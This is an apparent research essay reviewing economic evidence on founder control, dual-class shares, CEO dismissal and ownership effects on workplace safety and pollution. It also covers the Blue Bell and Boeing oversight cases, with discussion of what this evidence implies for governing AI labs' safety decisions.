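Besides changing the leader, a founder's death can worry lenders, tie up shares in an estate and leave the company unable to ask the founder for advice. Becker and Hvide attribute most of the harm to losing an unusually valuable person rather than to the disruption of changing leaders. Medeiros (2021) found that Brazilian start-ups became 7 percentage points more likely to default on their debts after a founder died, mainly where the founder had also been a manager.

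This evidence also weakens one of the checks on the Danish succession study. Bennedsen and his colleagues repeated their analysis using the departing executive's death as the instrument, and estimated that family successors cut profitability by 3.7 points. If deaths hurt companies directly, as they seem to in Norway, the death may have caused some of that drop.

A leader's departure can hurt a young company even when the cause isn't death. Wang (2019), in *Young Firm Manager Turnover and Performance*, used a local business-support policy in Britain that gave some managers better opportunities elsewhere, and found that young firms did significantly worse after a senior manager left.

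### When investors replace a founder

Venture capital firms often replace founders. In simple comparisons, start-ups whose founders were replaced were less likely to be sold or listed on a stock market, according to Ewens and Marx's summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2017). But investors may be most likely to replace a founder when the start-up is already in trouble.

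In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx (2018) used changes that 14 US states made between 1995 and 2016 to the law on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving to join a competitor. The more strictly courts enforce these agreements, the fewer experienced executives investors can choose from to replace a founder. The changes applied to healthy and failing start-ups alike.

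With this instrument, the result reversed: replacing a founder improved performance. This estimate is valid only if the legal changes affected start-ups solely through the supply of new leaders. That assumption is harder to accept than the equivalent one about a child's sex, because a law that frees executives to move can also free engineers. A start-up might then do better because it hired good engineers, or worse because it lost them.

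Investors also have a wider choice of successors than families do. *Prominent Investor Influence on Startup* found that when well-known investors replaced a start-up's chief executive, the new one nearly always came from outside and had already run another investor-backed start-up. In Chen's Danish sample, start-ups that replaced their founder were much more likely to fail, but those that survived grew considerably faster. Some of the failures probably reflect trouble that began before the founder left.

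### Founders at the head of large companies

Adams and her colleagues were more favourable to founders, finding that founder chief executives improved company performance. Their instruments were the proportion of a company's founders who had died and the number of people who had founded it, both of which affect whether a founder is available to be chief executive. The effect was larger than in a simple comparison, which suggests that that comparison understated founders' contribution.

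Neither instrument is close to randomly assigned. Companies whose founders have died tend to be older, and a team of five founders may build a different kind of company from a founder working alone. Adams and colleagues also compared companies by who held the chief executive's post, not by who controlled the votes. A founder can do the job well under a board that can dismiss him, so their result is not direct evidence for giving founders extra votes.

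Pérez-González found 12 cases in which a chief executive who belonged to the founding family or held a large block of shares died unexpectedly. The share price rose in ten of them, and the average gain was 6.6%. Investors may have thought the leader had stayed too long, or they may have expected a takeover bid now that a major obstacle was gone, but 12 cases are too few to tell which.

### How losing a founder can hurt and replacing one can help

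The Norwegian deaths and the American replacements seem to contradict each other, but both results could hold even in the same group of companies. Suppose there are ten start-ups. In seven of them, the founder is worth $10 million more to the company than the best available replacement. In the other three, the founder is worth $10 million less. If founders die at random, the average loss is

(7 × $10 million − 3 × $10 million) ÷ 10 = $4 million.

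If investors can identify the three weak founders and replace only them, each of those companies gains $10 million. A researcher who studied founders' deaths would conclude that founders are valuable, while one who studied replacements would conclude that companies gain by replacing founders.

In this example, hired managers are worse than founders on average, so investors gain only by replacing the right founders. If they replaced three at random, they would expect to lose $4 million on each, and if they replaced all ten, they would lose $40 million in total. The results for heirs are consistent with this, since a family that considers only its own children will often miss the best available successor.

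When a founder controls the votes, no one else can make this choice. The seven good founders stay, as supporters of founder control want, but the three weak ones also stay unless they agree to leave. The natural experiments do not show how many founders fall into each group.

### How much of this applies to AI labs

These studies measure profit, growth, survival and the chance of a sale or listing, but not safety. A new chief executive could improve all of these outcomes by spending less on testing. Their closest measure of risk is bankruptcy. Danish companies run by relatives were no less likely to go bankrupt than those run by hired managers, so the hired managers don't seem to have raised profits by putting the company at greater risk. But a financially sound lab can still release a model that harms outsiders.

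The companies studied also differ greatly from AI labs. The studies with the most convincing chance events, in Denmark and Norway, mostly cover small firms. Pérez-González studied larger companies, with average assets of more than $1 billion, but had no chance event to use. A four-person company may lose its only engineer when its founder dies, while a lab with thousands of employees would lose a much smaller part of its expertise. The lab might still depend on its founder to raise money and keep senior researchers.

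There are too few AI labs for a similar study of safety. Bennedsen and his colleagues had nearly 4,700 successions in which the departing executive had a child, and their estimate still ranged from about 1 to 16 points.

The evidence on heirs has little direct bearing on young companies whose founders are still in charge. It may become more relevant when those founders leave, because a controlling founder who considers only loyal colleagues as successors is choosing from a small pool, as is one who considers only family.

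The argument for being able to replace a founder applies to safety only if the people with that power can recognise a bad safety decision. Investors can see falling sales within months, but a reckless release may cause no visible harm for years, if ever. A cautious founder who delays a model will also look worse on every measure in these studies than one who releases it, so investors who rely on those measures could remove a founder who was right about safety.

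The Norwegian results also suggest why a board might hesitate to dismiss a founder even when it has the votes. If directors expect the company to lose much of its value without the founder, they have a strong reason to tolerate a decision they think is unsafe. Staff and investors who expect the same loss have a reason to demand his return.

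## Comparisons across thousands of companies

The most convincing natural experiments cover mostly small firms. Economists studying large listed companies, which are closer in size to the leading AI labs, usually compare companies whose founders chose how to divide the votes. These comparisons cover more companies and more decades, but they are easier to misread. A founder with a promising product can demand extra votes and attract a high share price, so extra votes can accompany high share prices even if they don't help the company.

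### Founders and heirs at large American companies

In *Founding-Family Ownership and Firm Performance* (2003), Anderson and Reeb studied the large US companies in the S&P 500 from 1992 to 1999. Founding families were present in about a third of the companies. These family firms performed better than the rest, and did better under a chief executive from the family than under an outsider.

That result groups founders with their descendants. *How Do Family Ownership, Control and Management Affect Firm Value?* (Villalonga and Amit, 2006) separated the two in Fortune 500 companies between 1994 and 2000. Family ownership was associated with a higher company value only where the founder was chief executive, or chaired the board with a hired chief executive. Companies run by descendants were worth less than companies without a family owner. The founder's advantage also shrank where the family held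 extra votes through dual-class shares or similar devices.

Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, found that founders ran 11% of the largest listed US companies. Investing equally in each of these founder-run companies from 1993 to 2002 would have beaten the benchmark by 8.3 percentage points a year. The margin fell to 4.4 points after Fahlenbrach controlled for differences in industry, company and chief executive, so these differences accounted for nearly half of it.

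Fahlenbrach compared companies by who was chief executive, not by who controlled the votes, so his result is only weak evidence for giving founders extra votes.

### When votes exceed stakes

Research on dual-class shares deals more directly with what happens when a leader holds a larger share of the votes than of the money at risk. Much of it measures a company's value by Tobin's q, roughly the company's market value divided by the value of its assets. Adams and Ferreira (2026) review this work in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* and find it inconclusive.

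Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) assembled the first comprehensive list of US dual-class companies, covering 1995 to 2002. Insiders held on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the cash-flow rights. Company value rose with insiders' cash-flow rights and fell with their votes. They then tried to test whether these relationships were causal by using facts about each company at its listing, such as whether it was named after a person. The relationship between cash-flow rights and value mostly held up, but the one between votes and value almost entirely disappeared. Adams and Ferreira distrust the method because a company named after its founder probably still has the founder or family around, which may itself affect value.

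Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) examined how shareholders might lose money at 503 of the same companies between 1995 and 2003. They divided the insiders' share of the votes by their cash stake. Where this ratio was higher, chief executives earned more, investors valued the company's cash and large capital projects less, and the share price reacted worse to acquisition announcements.

Their result on takeovers is the most relevant to whether anyone corrects a leader. When investors responded badly to a planned purchase, companies with a high ratio were less likely to abandon it. A falling share price is a public warning from people with money at stake, and these controllers were more inclined to ignore it. Safety staff who object to a release usually have no similar public signal to support their case.

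The ratio doesn't distinguish a founder with 60% of the votes and a 30% stake from one with 80% and 40%, because it is 2 for both. Masulis and his colleagues never included votes and stakes as separate variables, so small stakes may explain their results better than large votes do. They also could not rule out that wasteful founders are the ones who seek extra votes.

Evidence on boards is mixed. Baran and Forst (2015) studied 189 dual-class companies between 2000 and 2012. Where the gap between voting power and ownership stakes was wider, boards had fewer independent directors, less experience, and more employees and relatives. Adams and Ferreira compared 3,290 companies that listed between 2000 and 2025 and found almost no difference between dual-class and single-class boards in size, age or the proportion of non-executive directors. But they could not measure whether those non-executives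 were truly independent or, for example, old friends of the founder.

### An early advantage that fades

Company age explains some of the disagreement. *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2024) examined US companies between 1980 and 2019, matching 563 newly listed dual-class companies with single-class companies of similar size, industry and profitability. At the end of the listing year, the dual-class companies had an average q of 3.20, about 14% higher than the 2.81 average for their matches. With further controls, the dual-class companies still had a higher q through year six, but from year seven theirs was about 0.2 lower.

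The early premium appeared only at dual-class companies that a founder under 49 helped run, where q was about 0.7 higher than at single-class companies. Over the first eight years, insiders' average cash stake fell from 44% to 34%, and the gap between their share of the votes and their cash stake grew from 15 to 23 percentage points. The later discount appeared mainly at companies where this gap had widened. This fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument about founders who sell their shares but keep their votes.

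Kim and Michaely's *Sticking around Too Long* found a similar pattern among 920 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015. Young dual-class companies traded at a premium of roughly 9%, which they lost as they matured. Older ones also fell behind single-class companies in profit margins, labour productivity and innovation.

Both studies mostly compare different companies with each other. *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026), which replaces the earlier paper, follows 186 companies as they moved from one class of shares to two and compares them with companies that kept one. The two groups' values had moved in parallel before the change. In the year of the change, q at the companies that switched rose by 0.21 relative to the comparison group. It stayed higher for about five years, and the difference had essentially disappeared by the tenth.

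This is better evidence of cause and effect, though a founder may ask for extra votes just when they expect the company to do well for a few years. To reduce this problem, Kim and colleagues used the New York Stock Exchange's ban on dual-class shares, which lasted until 1986. They compared companies on other exchanges that adopted these shares in the early 1980s with similar companies on the New York exchange, which could not adopt them. The estimated gain was about 0.28, but it is based on only 22 changes.

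The new study also contradicts the old one on innovation. After companies adopted dual-class shares, they produced more patents that later patents cited, and the increase lasted. Kim and colleagues think that founders put more effort into projects tied to the company if nobody can fire them afterward. If so, a founder who cannot be fired may help an AI lab advance faster. That progress could include safety research, but it could also bring dangerous capabilities sooner, and a count of cited patents does not distinguish between these outcomes.

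### How long special votes should last

These findings are the main empirical argument for sunsets. Morningstar's *SpaceX Misses the Spot for Governance-Focused Investors* reports that the Council of Institutional Investors, an American association of large shareholders, wants special votes to end within seven years of listing. Cremers and his colleagues favour a time limit of at least seven years.

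Estimates differ on when dual-class shares stop raising a company's value and when they begin to lower it. In the University of Notre Dame's announcement of an early version of the study by Cremers and his colleagues, the premium disappeared after about six years (Roddel, 2018). Kim and colleagues found that the gain from adopting dual-class shares took about ten years to disappear. In their simpler comparison of companies by age, dual-class companies were worth significantly less only at around fifty years after listing. These figures are averages, and there may be no discount at all when a founder keeps a large stake. A sunset that takes effect when the founder's stake falls below a set level would therefore address the apparent cause of the discount more directly than one that takes effect on a set date.

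Many dual-class companies already have a sunset, but it rarely ends the dual-class structure. About two thirds of the dual-class companies that Kim and Michaely studied had one, according to Adams and Ferreira. Most took effect only when the founder transferred shares or sold enough to fall below a threshold, which the founder could avoid doing. Of the companies that listed with dual-class shares between 1994 and 2015, only 15% had moved to a single class by the end of that period. Kim and Michaely therefore suggested rules that a controller cannot avoid, such as an age limit or a regular vote by the other shareholders.

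Kim's later work with Levit and Michaely shifts the emphasis to a drawback of sunsets, which is that a founder who knows that control will end may put less effort into the company from the start. As evidence, they found that value fell when companies without a sunset merged their share classes, but did not noticeably change at companies with one. They infer that founders facing a sunset had less extra effort to withdraw. A simpler explanation is that investors knew the change was coming and had already allowed for it in the price.

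Belgium's parliament abolished dual-class shares in 1934. Four years earlier, companies with these shares made up half of the Belgian stock market by value. In a study by Moortgat and colleagues (2025) that Adams and Ferreira summarise, share prices rose at companies that had adopted the structure late and fell slightly at those that had used it since their founding. Investors apparently thought the structure suited some companies and harmed others, which is a problem for any time limit that applies to all companies.

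The most vigorous recent defence of dual-class shares is Sonnenfeld and Tian's July 2026 Fortune article, *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*. They argue that a controlling owner solves the old problem of a hired manager who owns no stock and answers to nobody because the shareholders are too scattered to act. They reject fixed sunsets. They report that more than half of the ten best-performing dual-class companies of the past two decades had controllers who had stayed beyond twenty years, and that every one of those controllers did better after the first ten years than during them.

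That comparison is close to circular because Sonnenfeld and Tian chose the companies for their results over the past twenty years. For a controller who took charge 25 years ago, that period includes only half of the first ten years but all of the later ones. A company that did badly in those later years would probably not have been chosen. Sonnenfeld and Tian also point out that Enron, Lehman Brothers, FTX and Theranos were single-class or private companies. But founders can control private companies too, so these examples show only that a company can fail disastrously without dual-class shares.

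They concede that dual-class shares are wrong for most companies and that results cluster at the extremes of great success and ruin. Their warning signs include ageing founders who won't leave and controllers who spend company money on vanity projects. But investors usually recognise these signs only after they have given up the votes they would need to respond.

Caroline Escott of Railpen, a British pension investor, says that companies with dual-class shares and no time limit on them generally underperform. According to Morningstar, Bebchuk argues that even if Elon Musk is the best leader for SpaceX now, he may not always be.

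A sunset's effect on an AI lab depends heavily on when the company listed. Facebook listed in 2012, so a seven-year sunset would have ended Zuckerberg's extra votes in 2019, before the current race to build frontier AI. SpaceX, which develops AI as well as rockets, listed in June 2026, so the same rule would change nothing there until 2033.

### Why stock returns seem to favour dual-class companies

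A 2024 study cited by Reuters found that companies with two or more share classes in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US companies, earned investors higher average returns than single-class companies over both five and ten years. Such returns are possible even if dual-class shares make companies less valuable.

Suppose two companies each earn $8 a year per share. Investors pay $100 for a share in the first but only $80 for a share in the second, because they distrust its controller. The first share earns 8% a year on its purchase price and the second earns 10%. The second gives a higher return because its lower price already accounts for investors' distrust.

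*The Control Risk Premium* (Anderson, Ottolenghi and colleagues, 2018) found that dual-class companies under founding families had low valuations but beat the expected return by 3.5 percentage points a year. A later version, covering the Russell 3000 from 2001 to 2017, put the margin at about 2.5 points over single-class companies without a founding family. Anderson and his colleagues interpret the extra return as compensation for the risk of having a family in control. Gompers and his colleagues also found lower valuations, but no unusual returns, between 1995 and 2002.

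Weighting companies by size can turn an average loss into a gain. In a hypothetical group of a hundred dual-class companies, one is worth $1 trillion and the others $1 billion each. If the largest doubles in value and the rest lose 10%, the average return is a loss of 8.9% when every company counts equally, but a gain of about 90% when companies are weighted by size. Alphabet and Meta both have dual-class shares, so a size-weighted result for the past decade depends heavily on those two companies. The equal-weighted figure is more useful to someone asking whether a typical founder should have extra votes.

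A study that ends in 2002 also covers different kinds of company from one that ends in 2024. Dual-class companies in the 1990s were often family or media businesses. Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter (2008) examined 2,622 companies that listed between 1990 and 1998 and found that investors paid less for the dual-class ones, relative to earnings, from the day they listed onwards. Since about 2015, founders of technology companies have dominated dual-class listings. Adams and Ferreira calculate that the proportion of new US listings with unequal votes rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025. Most technology listings since 2020 have had unequal votes.

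The comparison group matters just as much. In the full sample that Cremers and his colleagues used, dual-class companies were worth less than single-class ones on average. The early premium appeared only when they compared each dual-class company with a single-class one of similar size in the same industry, and such pairs can still differ in other ways. Founding families held the high-vote shares at 89% of the dual-class companies that Anderson and his colleagues studied, so a comparison with all single-class companies may measure the effect of family control more than the effect of unequal voting rights.

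The answer can even depend on whether a study measures the level of profitability or its trend, because a company can be more profitable than its rivals while its lead shrinks. Chief Executive's *Dual-Class Shares Are More Popular Than Ever. Do They Actually Juice Performance?* reports that a study by the proxy adviser ISS found that profitability improved more slowly at dual-class companies.

### Whether boards dismiss leaders who do badly

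None of these measures shows whether anyone can correct a leader. The closest evidence is how often chief executives lose their jobs after poor results. Companies rarely announce a dismissal as such, so *Performance-induced CEO turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2020) estimates how many departures would not have happened if the company had done well. For example, if 6% of chief executives left each year when results were good and 12% left across all companies, half of all departures would be due to performance. The paper's estimate is 38% to 55%, well above the share of departures that are openly forced.

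Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, thinks boards fire chief executives too rarely. His model explains the rate of firings only if the average board behaves as though replacing the chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million. He attributes most of that cost to entrenchment, and estimates that eliminating entrenchment would raise shareholder value by about 3%.

Smart and his colleagues found that in the 1990s, chief executives of dual-class companies left slightly less often than others and were less likely to lose their jobs over poor profits. *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms* (Aran, Broughman and Pollman, 2026) reaches a different result for recent venture-backed companies. It matches each of 79 dual-class companies that listed between 2002 and 2020 with two single-class ones. Dual-class chief executives had a longer median tenure after listing, 5.6 years against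 4.4, because other companies bought only 16% of the dual-class group, compared with 32% of the single-class group. Excluding those sales, chief executives in both groups left at a rate of 7% to 8% a year. The paper attributes 66% of departures at dual-class companies to performance and 59% at single-class companies, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Adams and Ferreira find a similar result in a larger sample with 466 dual-class companies. Over the ten years after listing, a chief executive could expect to stay 6.2 years at a dual-class company and 6.5 at a single-class one. Founders stayed about 1.1 years longer than other chief executives under either share structure. This could be because boards are reluctant to dismiss founders or because founders do better work.

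The count of departures does not show that a controlling founder is as easy to remove as any other chief executive. Dual-class shares often give control to someone other than the chief executive. Field and Lowry (2022) found that in nearly 60% of dual-class listings between 1988 and 2017, the chief executive held less than a tenth of the votes. Whoever does hold the votes can dismiss such a chief executive. The count also includes resignations, so a founder with most of the votes who steps down after a bad year is counted as a correction, even though nobody could have forced the founder out.

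Aran and colleagues checked whether chief executives with more votes stayed longer and found no link, but they had only 79 dual-class companies and could easily have missed one. They found that the voting power of venture capital investors predicted departures, which suggests that it matters who else has votes. Share prices rose when dual-class companies replaced their chief executives but not when single-class companies did, perhaps because the dual-class leaders had stayed too long.

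These companies all had venture capital backing, so the results may not apply to older family firms. The results also do not cover unlisted companies. Gao, Harford and Li (2017), in *CEO Turnover–Performance Sensitivity in Private Firms*, found that large private companies replaced their chief executives less often than public companies did and responded less to poor performance. This is a reason to expect a lab to correct problems more slowly before it sells shares to the public.

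### From yearly averages to a single release

For shareholders, a young company run by its founder is often a good investment, and the founder's extra votes seem to do little harm in the first years. Boards at such companies do replace leaders who lose money, but a bad safety decision usually needs a much faster response than that.

At the rate Aran and her colleagues measured, a chief executive has about a 0.4% chance of leaving in any given three weeks. Boards that act at that pace can respond to several disappointing years, but hardly ever to a release date three weeks away. To stop a release, they need the power to overrule the chief executive on that one decision, and the studies of dismissal do not measure how often boards do so. The takeover results of Masulis and his colleagues are closer to such a measure. In their study, the companies whose insiders had the most votes relative to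 their stakes were the least likely to back down from a takeover.

Dual-class companies are also less likely to be bought, so control is less likely to change through a takeover. This matters less for safety than for shareholders, because a buyer pays for a lab to get its models and may be in more of a hurry to release them than the founder was.

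## Ownership and safety in industries where mistakes injure people

Share prices and dismissals mostly measure how well a company's leaders serve its owners. In some industries, governments require companies to report injuries, safety violations and pollution, and economists have matched these reports with data on ownership and finances. Their findings bear more directly on safety oversight than any study of profit does, though most of the harms reported are common and fairly small.

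### Forecasts, debt and injuries

Investors compare a listed company's quarterly earnings with stock analysts' forecasts, and even a narrow miss can sharply lower the share price. eBay's once fell 22% after its earnings came in one cent per share below the forecast. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined US companies that met or barely beat their forecasts, since these were the most likely to have strained to reach them. About one worker in 24 at these companies suffered an injury, compared with one in 27 at other companies, according to OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety*. Companies that missed their forecasts had fewer injuries than those that just reached them, so bad management alone would not explain the gap.

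*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), the researchers' summary of their study, links the extra injuries to heavier workloads and to cuts in spending that can include training and supervision. The pattern was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries did more to raise employers' workers' compensation costs, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

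*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts followed, especially where internal governance was weak. Outside scrutiny may therefore improve safety, even though pressure to meet quarterly earnings targets harms it. An unlisted lab has no earnings forecasts to meet, but a promised launch date could create similar pressure.

A shortage of money also seems to make workplaces more dangerous. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied injury records from 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by about 22% of its assets, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries per hour worked the following year. Injuries did not predict later debt, so they probably didn't cause the borrowing.

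Cohn and Wardlaw then examined three events that changed how much cash some companies had. A 2004 tax break let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply, the financial crisis hurt companies whose debts were coming due, and changes in the oil price affected how much oil producers could spend on their other businesses. Injuries generally fell when companies had more cash and rose when they had less. The oil test covered only 19 producers, but some other factor is unlikely to have produced the same pattern in all three cases.

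Pressure from lenders can also make companies less safe. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety got worse after companies broke the terms of their loans and creditors pushed them to cut costs. The harm may extend to customers, since a working paper by Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, which Cohn and Wardlaw cite, found that companies with more debt were more likely to recall products. A founder with most of the votes can't be dismissed but can still run out of money, so founder control alone does not protect the safety budget of a lab that depends on outside funding.

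### What happens to injuries when the owner changes

Private equity firms buy whole companies, largely with borrowed money, and usually sell them a few years later. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that injury rates fell after buyouts of 244 listed US companies between 1997 and 2007, although the findings on debt would suggest a rise. The study compared 13,452 of these companies' workplaces with others of similar size in the same industries. From the four years before a buyout to the four years after it, annual injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 workers, or 11% to 15%. Surprise inspections also found fewer violations, so the drop probably wasn't just underreporting.

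The improvement was smaller after buyouts that used more debt, as the earlier study would predict. It was not linked to visible changes to the board, such as a new chair or extra directors, and was smaller where the chief executive was new. Executives told Cohn and his colleagues that the new owners collected more information, in some cases specifically about safety, and monitored it throughout the company. If the executives are right, the main change was that the people in charge knew more.

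These private equity owners had a financial reason to reduce injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies with higher injury rates were worth less, and a firm that owns nearly all of a company gets nearly all of any gain in value from making it safer.

Coal mining provides evidence on the opposite change, from private to public ownership. In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2021) followed American mines that were bought by listed companies or whose owners went public. They compared each mine before and after the change, which held constant the type of coal and the basic extraction method. After the change, miners produced 13.2% more coal per hour. Violations that inspectors thought unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57%, but Gilje and Wittry found no evidence that the new owners turned to the most dangerous practices. Deaths increased fourfold relative to the sample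 average, though this estimate must rely on far fewer events.

A manager can profit from this kind of risk because the accident will probably not happen while he is in charge. Suppose a shortcut raises the yearly chance of a fatal accident from 1% to 2%, and the manager who takes it stays for six years. The chance of no accident in that time is

0.98⁶ ≈ 89%.

Nearly nine out of ten such managers would leave with a good record.

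Safety at listed companies' mines deteriorated only in years when coal prices were falling. In those years, shareholders who each own a small stake find it hard to tell an unlucky manager from a bad one, so managers may take risks to protect their jobs. When the regulator's inspection offices closed or moved much farther away, violations rose at listed companies' mines but not at private companies' mines. The effect of listing appeared only at mines near the company's headquarters, perhaps because private owners had taken more care where they lived among the miners.

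In Chen and Wittry's data (*Production and Externalities*, 2026), a move from private to public ownership raised output by 11% and safety violations by 33%. The increases were smaller at companies with independent boards or large, committed institutional investors, and where unions or safety enforcement were strong. Chen and Wittry argue that the increases are partly explained by pay. When shareholders can't easily watch managers, they rely more on bonuses for results, which reward managers for pushing a mine too hard.

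They tested this explanation using political decisions in the mid-2010s that forced two large public investment funds, one Californian and one Norwegian, to sell their shares in companies that mined coal for power stations. The funds could keep their shares in producers of coal for steelmaking. Output and violations rose only at the companies whose shares the funds had to sell. Those companies also raised the profit targets for their managers' bonuses. This is better evidence of cause than a comparison of companies that chose to list their shares, but producers of power-station coal were also under other political and financial pressure at the time. The two coal studies share an author and cover the same industry, so they are not fully independent.

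We can't learn much about dual-class shares from coal mines or buyouts, because the private owners usually had both the votes and most of the money at stake, while a lab's founder may have the votes with a much smaller stake. Another difference is that a coal company may pass to scattered shareholders, while a lab that goes public under its founder's control still has someone with the power to oversee its managers, unless the founder is also the chief executive.

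### Harm to people outside the company

Workplace injuries cost an employer money through fines, lost working time and higher wages. Greenhouse gases mostly harm people who have no connection with the company that emits them, so they are a better comparison for many of the harms an AI model could cause.

*Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) compared US companies' emissions between 2007 and 2016. Independent private companies emitted about a third of a standard deviation less than similar listed companies, and environmental regulators penalised them less often. Companies owned by private equity firms emitted about as much as listed ones. Private equity owners may therefore reduce the harms that cost them money but not those that fall on outsiders, as the theory of cash stakes predicts. The contrast is only suggestive, because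 the injury study followed the same workplaces through a change of owner, while the pollution study mostly compared different companies.

Shive and Forster's result is also weak support for founder control. Fewer than one in ten companies in their emissions data were independent and private, and the most common type of private energy company was a customer-owned cooperative. Among listed companies, those with larger boards and more mutual fund investors emitted less.

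Studies of controlling owners have mixed findings. In *Socioemotional Wealth and Corporate Responses to Institutional Pressures*, Berrone, Cruz and colleagues (2010) found that, among 194 listed US companies, those under family control had better environmental records, particularly near where they were based. They think families were protecting their standing in the community. This concern for reputation may not extend to employees, since IESE's *Social responsibility in family firms* (2015) reports that family firms were less likely to adopt social practices that benefit people inside the company.

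*Controlled Firms, Preferences, and Carbon Emissions* covers 3,769 companies in 35 countries and used language models to help estimate how much each controlling owner cared about the environment. Compared with companies without a controller, controlled companies emitted about 25% more carbon if their owners cared little and about the same amount if their owners cared a lot. If this also holds for AI safety, a lab controlled by a careless founder would be more dangerous than a lab without a controller, while one controlled by a careful founder would be no safer.

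Theory does not clearly favour large owners either. *Firm Ownership and Pollution* predicts that small shareholders will want a company to spend more on avoiding pollution than large shareholders will, because they lose less profit from the spending. Similarly, a founder with a small stake loses less from a delay.

AI harms could be rarer and much larger than mining accidents, and harder to measure. Inspectors record mining injuries in a standard form and can often see what caused them, but people may disagree about whether a model contributed to a fraud or a cyberattack. Local ties would also restrain a lab less than a coal company, because a model can hurt people far away. Since there are too few labs for large comparisons, the records of individual disasters are also worth examining.

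### Blue Bell and the duty to oversee

In early 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries, a family-run American company, caused an outbreak of the bacterial infection listeria that killed three people. Blue Bell recalled everything it sold, closed all its plants and laid off more than a third of its staff, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. It needed rescue financing that sharply reduced the existing owners' stakes, Mondaq (2019) reports.

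In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued a company's directors for failing to oversee food safety. Three of the ten people he sued had the surname Kruse. The company's managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before an outbreak. The shareholder, who had obtained the company's records, said the board's minutes for that year never mentioned the reports, according to VanHofwegen's case brief, *Marchand v. Barnhill*. A lower court dismissed the case, but Delaware's supreme court overturned the dismissal in an opinion by Strine.

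Lawyers call such suits Caremark claims, after an earlier Delaware case. Directors can breach their duty of oversight by making no good-faith attempt to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to them, or by ignoring its warnings. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that the system must cover "mission critical" matters, which for an ice cream maker include food safety. A board can't leave these matters entirely to managers.

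The same law firm quotes the courts' description of a Caremark claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. *Delaware Supreme Court Says Plaintiff Pled Viable Caremark Claim* (2019) notes one reason: shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job, and not just that they were careless. The decision to sue also normally belongs to the board, so shareholders suing on the company's behalf must first show that too few directors could make that decision impartially.

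The Blue Bell ruling lowered this second hurdle somewhat. The court found reason to doubt one director's independence because of his personal and business relationships, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Directors May have Breached Caremark Duties* (2019). But it decided only that the case could go ahead, not that the directors had breached their duty.

Lawyers responded by advising boards to keep better records. Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2020) stress that minutes should record directors' discussions of the company's legal compliance and ability to operate, and their response to any problems. Keeping such records may lead a board to ask about safety, but the records also protect directors who ask and then accept a weak answer.

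### Boeing before and after its reforms

Boeing had no controlling family, and professional managers ran it. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. No board committee had the specific job of overseeing aircraft safety, and the board did not regularly discuss the subject, according to StudyBuddy Pro's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*.

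In 2021 a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, allowed most of a shareholder suit against Boeing's directors to proceed. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) describes two grounds, which match the two ways directors can breach their duty of oversight. Before the first crash, the directors had allegedly failed to set up any system for overseeing safety. Between the crashes, they had allegedly ignored signs that something was wrong with the aircraft. Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* reports that the judge dismissed the claims against the company's officers. In the *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification*, the directors objected that she had seen only part of the record.

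The parties settled that November, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Boeing received $237.5 million under the settlement because the shareholders had sued on its behalf. It also agreed to create an independent Aerospace Safety Committee, have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separate the posts of chief executive and chair. A new safety organisation would report to the chief engineer and directly to the committee.

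The new committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. Directors heard about defects in parts from Spirit AeroSystems, which made about 70% of each 737 MAX. In October 2023 they approved a $100 million investment to support the supplier. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet, apparently because of poor manufacturing.

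Shareholders sued again, and Zurn (2026) dismissed the case in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. She found that the board had been attentive to safety and had received many reports about manufacturing problems and managers' efforts to fix them. None of these reports had alerted the directors to continuing violations of law or to a risk of serious damage to the company. Much of the reporting was unrelated to the cause of the blowout.

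Boeing's reforms gave the board far more information but did not prevent another dangerous failure, though they may have prevented others that nobody knows about. A director who reads hundreds of warnings about ordinary defects may not recognise the one that matters, and the reports still come mostly from the managers whose work is in question. The company also set up a confidential system for employees to raise concerns. It received fewer reports in 2023, which could mean that there were fewer problems or that employees were less willing to speak.

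Protecting employees who speak up seems to reduce injuries. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, studied US states that forbade employers to fire workers for whistleblowing or claiming compensation for an injury. They attribute 14% of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994 to these rules. Some of the benefit may have come from making injuries more expensive for employers, rather than from managers and directors learning more about hazards.

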